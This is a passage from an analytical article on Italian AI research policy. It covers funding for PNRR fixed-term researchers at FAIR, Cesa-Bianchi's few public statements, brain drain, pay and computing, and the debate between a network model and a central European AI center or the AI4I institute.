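The most important change for the researchers on fixed-term contracts came from outside FAIR. The state now helps universities hire people who held such contracts on PNRR projects. MUR's *Decreto Ministeriale n. 193* (2026) cites €11.3 million a year from 2026 and a further €38.7 million a year from 2027, with no end date. Universities have until the end of 2026 to finish hiring people whose contracts expired in 2025, and until the end of 2027 for those whose contracts expire in 2026. Under a parallel scheme in MUR's *Decreto Ministeriale n. 195* (2026), public research bodies such as the CNR share €7.27 million a year from 2026, rising to €8.72 million, and must cover half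 the cost of each hire from their ordinary hiring budgets.

This funding is recurring, so it partly addresses the objection about temporary posts. But it covers PNRR researchers in every field, and employers have to pay part of the cost. It is unclear how many of FAIR's 150 fixed-term researchers will benefit.

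## What he has said about funding, talent and Italy's standing

The future of FAIR's researchers depends on decisions about money and hiring, and Cesa-Bianchi has said little in public about either. His one recorded policy statement dates from 2018 and concerns Europe as a whole. He gave an interview about Italy in 2021 and was due to speak on a panel in 2025, but the material published about them doesn't quote him.

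### Statements from 2018 to 2026

In December 2018 the founders of ELLIS announced the network at NeurIPS in Montréal, and the Italian technology news site LineaEDP quoted Cesa-Bianchi on its aims. He said European AI research was behind the United States, Canada and China, and that ELLIS would try to revive it with an emphasis on safety and ethics. He also wanted a balance with industry, which was recruiting Europe's best talent even though companies knew research was essential. He proposed investing in researchers by creating ELLIS Fellows at European universities and research institutes.

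The founders' open letter that April had made the same complaints about investment and industry, so he was speaking for the group as much as himself. The remedy has also been smaller than the word "invest" suggests: ELLIS has appointed hundreds of Fellows, but a university that wants to match a company's offer to one of them must find the money elsewhere.

The four Milan universities presented their ELLIS unit in November 2021. Quotidiano di Ragusa's report, *Quattro università milanesi insieme per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2021), quoted the universities' leaders at length but not Cesa-Bianchi, the unit's first director. Ferruccio Resta, then rector of the Politecnico, said that bringing the best academic resources together was a duty to the country as well as to the city.

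A month later, Chiara Sabelli interviewed Cesa-Bianchi for the Italian science magazine *Scienza in rete* ("Science in the net"). The interview, *La sfida dell'IA per l'Italia* (2021), "The challenge of AI for Italy", survives as a revision record from 14 to 17 December, which gives the title and dates but not his answers.

In November 2023 AI scientists published the *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, an open letter asking the Italian government to support binding rules for large generative models in the EU's AI Act. They argued that without such rules, small European companies would bear the whole burden of compliance for products built on models they did not control. They considered voluntary codes inadequate because nobody could enforce them. The FAIR foundation and the CINI laboratory signed as institutions. Cesa-Bianchi had held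 posts in both projects, but the institutions' signatures are not evidence of his own view.

His next chance to discuss policy before a wide audience came on 10 December 2025, at the opening panel of FAIR's conference in Rome. ANSA streamed the session, according to I3P, a start-up incubator in Turin. Fondazione FAIR's *FAIR General Conference 2025* (2025) lists twelve speakers for the two-hour panel, which left about ten minutes each. Fondazione Bruno Kessler later published an account of the conference that quotes its own Paolo Traverso at length but does not mention Cesa-Bianchi.

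In February 2026 he answered quick questions in a video for ELLIS, including whether the field needs more data or better algorithms, and whether progress depends on breakthroughs or steady scaling (ELLIS, *Meet the Board*, 2026). The answers matter for funding, because a government should buy computers if progress comes mainly from scale and hire people if it comes from new ideas. The text that accompanies the video quotes only his recommendation of *Understanding Machine Learning*, a textbook he uses in his course. His career in theory is not enough to infer his other answers.

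In these texts, Cesa-Bianchi does not comment on Italy's rank in AI, the recovery money or researchers' pay. The evidence on those subjects comes from other people.

### Companies and other countries

In 2018, Cesa-Bianchi complained that companies were recruiting Europe's researchers. This differs from brain drain in the usual sense, which means people leaving the country, whoever employs them next.

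Concern about companies continued in 2026. In February the physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi said that AI research had moved dramatically from the public to the corporate sphere, according to the Accademia dei Lincei. A June dossier on large technology companies by Gruppo 2003 (2026), an association of Italian scientists, has a separate section on academic brain drain to the AI industry. However, Parisi was describing a general shift, and the academy's account includes no figure for Italians who left universities for companies.

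For *La Dolce Vita Paradox* (2025), the European think tank Interface analyzed nearly 25,000 profiles of people in Italy's AI workforce and interviewed some people working in the field. It found that 87.9% had taken their first degree in Italy. Switzerland was the top destination for Italians who left, and Germany, France and the UK also attracted many. The researchers attributed the departures mainly to higher pay abroad, and in Switzerland's case also to its closeness and a shared language.

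The 87.9% figure is approximate because the researchers used the country of a person's first degree as a stand-in for nationality. This method counts an Italian who came home after a first degree in London as foreign, and an Iranian with a first degree from Milan as Italian. The profiles also include many people who do no research. A ranking of destinations does not show how many people left.

Interface also cites figures showing that Italy lost about a third of each year's graduates between 2011 and 2021, across all subjects, and that only 2% of doctoral candidates want to go abroad permanently. These figures are hard to reconcile. People who plan to spend two years away may end up staying, which could explain some of the gap but hardly all of it. Neither figure is a departure rate for AI researchers.

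The two kinds of loss also overlap, since a researcher who leaves a Milan university for a company laboratory in Zurich has left both academia and Italy. Italian companies have spent comparatively little on research, so many of the best industrial research jobs are probably abroad. Italy's loss of researchers to other countries is better documented than its loss to companies, and recruitment by companies probably explains some of the moves abroad.

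Departures would matter less if Italy attracted enough replacements. It does reasonably well with students. In 2022/23, 7.4% of students at Milan's universities came from abroad, slightly above the national average of 6.8%. One academic told Interface that only 45 days passed between the offer of a doctoral place and arrival in Italy. But another interviewee, a young researcher from outside Europe, said that moving from a postdoc to an assistant professorship was so hard for non-Italians that staying was almost impossible. Several people also said that companies preferred Italians, and Italian over English as the working language.

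Italy may also be losing women from AI as their careers advance. Women hold 35.4% of entry-level AI jobs but only 14.2% of senior ones, a gap that the researchers attribute to unequal pay and inflexible working conditions. Some of the gap could reflect age, since today's senior staff began their careers when fewer women entered the field. The figures compare people at different career stages in the same period, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

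### Pay, computing power and scattered groups

Every professor, postdoctoral researcher and doctoral candidate Interface interviewed mentioned the financial limits of a career in Italy. The problem is worse in Milan, where housing is expensive relative to salaries. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but their complaint fits the low research pay that the government reported in 2021.

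Since 2010, Italy has tried to compensate with four tax schemes for skilled workers who move or return to the country. The most generous exempted 70% to 90% of their earnings from income tax. One interviewee said the scheme could double a salary. That is unlikely for a researcher, because take-home pay could double only if income tax had been taking about half the salary. The same person knew people who had gone abroad for two years just to qualify on their return.

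The government has since narrowed the tax break, citing €1.3 billion in lost revenue. Supporters can cite the 75,000 Italians who returned in 2021, 40% of them to Lombardy, but that figure covers every occupation and includes some people who would have returned anyway. Tax breaks also expire or change with the budget, and they don't help a researcher whose contract ends.

Computing power looks less scarce than pay, at least for some kinds of research. In 2025 the supercomputing consortium CINECA gave universities and research bodies more than 550 million free computing hours, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Research, Italia nominates Bologna for 'Frontier AI' artificial intelligence research centre*. Their estimated value was over €130 million, more than three times FAIR's annual grant. The hours served all the sciences, so AI groups received only a share, and a group training large language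 models can use up a big allocation quickly. But the need for computing depends heavily on the subject. Cesa-Bianchi's work on regret bounds consists mostly of proofs, which depend more on time and good colleagues than on computing power.

The claim that fragmentation is the main problem is harder to assess, because people use the word for different things. The government and FAIR's partners meant small groups spread around the country. At the Lincei meeting, the concern was fragmentation across Europe, together with dependence on foreign infrastructure. Pierluigi Contucci, a mathematical physicist in Bologna, was worried about rivalry between disciplines. He complained on his blog that many academic fields each saw themselves as the natural owner of AI, and he wanted new bodies to coordinate them (Contucci, 2020).

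Italian AI is already concentrated geographically. Lombardy has over 7,000 of the people in Interface's data, or about 28%, while several southern regions have fewer than 1,000 each. The four ELLIS universities in and around Milan could work together without moving anyone. For them, a lack of critical mass comes partly from how universities divide up posts and budgets.

At the Rome conference, Traverso argued for a shorter path from research to experiments with real users. AgID's (2024) summary of the national strategy for 2024–2026 similarly calls for better technology transfer. It also calls for Italy to consolidate its international competitiveness in research, which implies that the science was already seen as a strength. AgID's full document, *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*, has separate chapters on research, public administration, companies and training.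 The strategy aims to keep talent in Italy through "concrete prospects for personal and professional growth", in Interface's translation.

The evidence is strongest for pay and hiring. People in the field give these as their reasons for leaving or not coming, and neither more computing hours nor another joint project would remove them. More money would help only if it lasted long enough to fund permanent posts, which the PNRR money did not.

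### A network or a central institute

In 2020 Contucci proposed an AI research center, perhaps a European one, that would work like CERN, the particle physics laboratory. He also wanted a national agency modeled on the Italian Space Agency to connect universities with industry and direct resources. Italy had considered a central institute of its own. In *Programma strategico Ai in Italia*, a November 2021 post to the Nexa mailing list, Beppe (2021) observed that the institute in earlier drafts of the PNRR had become a "hub & spoke" architecture. He could not tell whether this would be a real research institution.

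Contucci returned to the European idea in October 2025, this time with Parisi and other colleagues. In *A Manifesto for the creation of a European Center for AI*, they asked for a non-profit center with a small permanent staff, medium-term fellowships and a changing group of visitors. Scientists would work beside software developers and engineers. The center would have its own computers and access to Europe's existing ones. A separate body would handle work with companies and protect young firms from premature takeovers.

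The nearly 80 named signatories include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, who did much to create modern deep learning. They also include Riccardo Zecchina, one of the original coordinators of the Milan ELLIS unit, and Giuseppe De Pietro, FAIR's president. Cesa-Bianchi is not on the printed list, but that is not evidence that he opposes the petition, which more than 1,700 people have signed online.

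The best argument for the center is that it could employ people, which ELLIS leaves to its host institutions. Contucci and colleagues promise competitive conditions, long-term support and freedom to pursue ambitious ideas. A center could also keep a team of scientists and engineers working on one large model for years, which is difficult when each works for a different university and depends on a different grant. Since it would be public, with open data and code, outsiders could check work that companies often keep secret.

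The proposal also has the full support of the research minister, Anna Maria Bernini. Accademia dei Lincei's *«Incontri Interdisciplinari» Presentazione Centro Europeo per intelligenza artificiale* (2026) lists her, Contucci and Parisi among the eight speakers at the proposal's presentation on 26 February 2026. Cesa-Bianchi, a corresponding fellow of the academy, was not one of them. Bernini has also put Bologna forward as a main site for Frontier AI, an EU initiative to develop advanced models.

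Defenders of a network can reply that the manifesto contains no budget, salary scale or staff numbers. The founders of ELLIS gave a cost for the central laboratories they proposed in 2018, but only two institutes have opened. A compact center would also have few permanent posts, and might fill them from universities that are already short of senior staff.

The comparison with CERN is also weaker than it looks. Particle physicists need to share an accelerator because no single university could build one, and their experiments happen where the machine is, whereas AI researchers can use a supercomputer from their own offices. A network can spread its benefits more widely, through joint doctoral supervision, visits and meetings. For example, according to the Modena ELLIS Unit, the ELLIS UnConference in December 2025 opened a week in which European researchers could present NeurIPS papers closer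 to home.

The center's promoters anticipated some of this. In Unibo Magazine's *Verso un Centro Europeo di Ricerca sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*, the Italian version of the manifesto, they promise to work with existing networks and computing facilities to avoid duplication. The English version is more cautious about safety. Its signatories want to prioritize open-source models only when they do not endanger the public, a condition missing from the Italian text. They also ask for research on AI that will not harm people. Cesa-Bianchi's 2018 statement has a similar emphasis on safety and ethics.

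The two camps also share members. Unibo Magazine reported that participants in the Bologna meeting on the center included Bernhard Schölkopf, who directs an ELLIS research program with Cesa-Bianchi, and Nuria Oliver, who directs the ELLIS foundation in Alicante. Two months later, Contucci was scheduled for the session on what should follow the PNRR at FAIR's conference, and Parisi was due to speak on the closing panel.

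AI4I, the state institute in Turin, is a more immediate alternative because it already exists and has €20 million a year to run on. This is more than the €15 million a year that any partnership of FAIR's type can receive after the PNRR, and two-thirds of the €30 million a year that ELLIS's founders thought one of their laboratories would need. Half of AI4I's budget would pay for 100 researchers at a full cost of €100,000 each. The institute's focus on industrial uses also addresses Italy's difficulty in turning research into patents and products, which a center for basic research might not address.

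The main objection to relying on AI4I is that one institute in Turin cannot replace a national research system. It would add posts in the north, where AI jobs are already concentrated, whereas FAIR had spokes in Bari and Calabria and quotas for southern institutions. An institute with an industrial mission is also a less obvious fit for a theorist like Cesa-Bianchi, whose results may take years to be applied. If Italy paid for AI4I by cutting university posts, it could weaken the groups that train the institute's future staff.

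Cesa-Bianchi has no recorded statement on either the European center or AI4I. In 2018 he spoke of supporting researchers at existing universities and institutes, which is closer to the network model, but he also helped found ELLIS, which at the time was asking for central laboratories. Finland has since combined the two approaches in its ELLIS institute. Italy could build a similar institute around its existing units if the government funded permanent posts.
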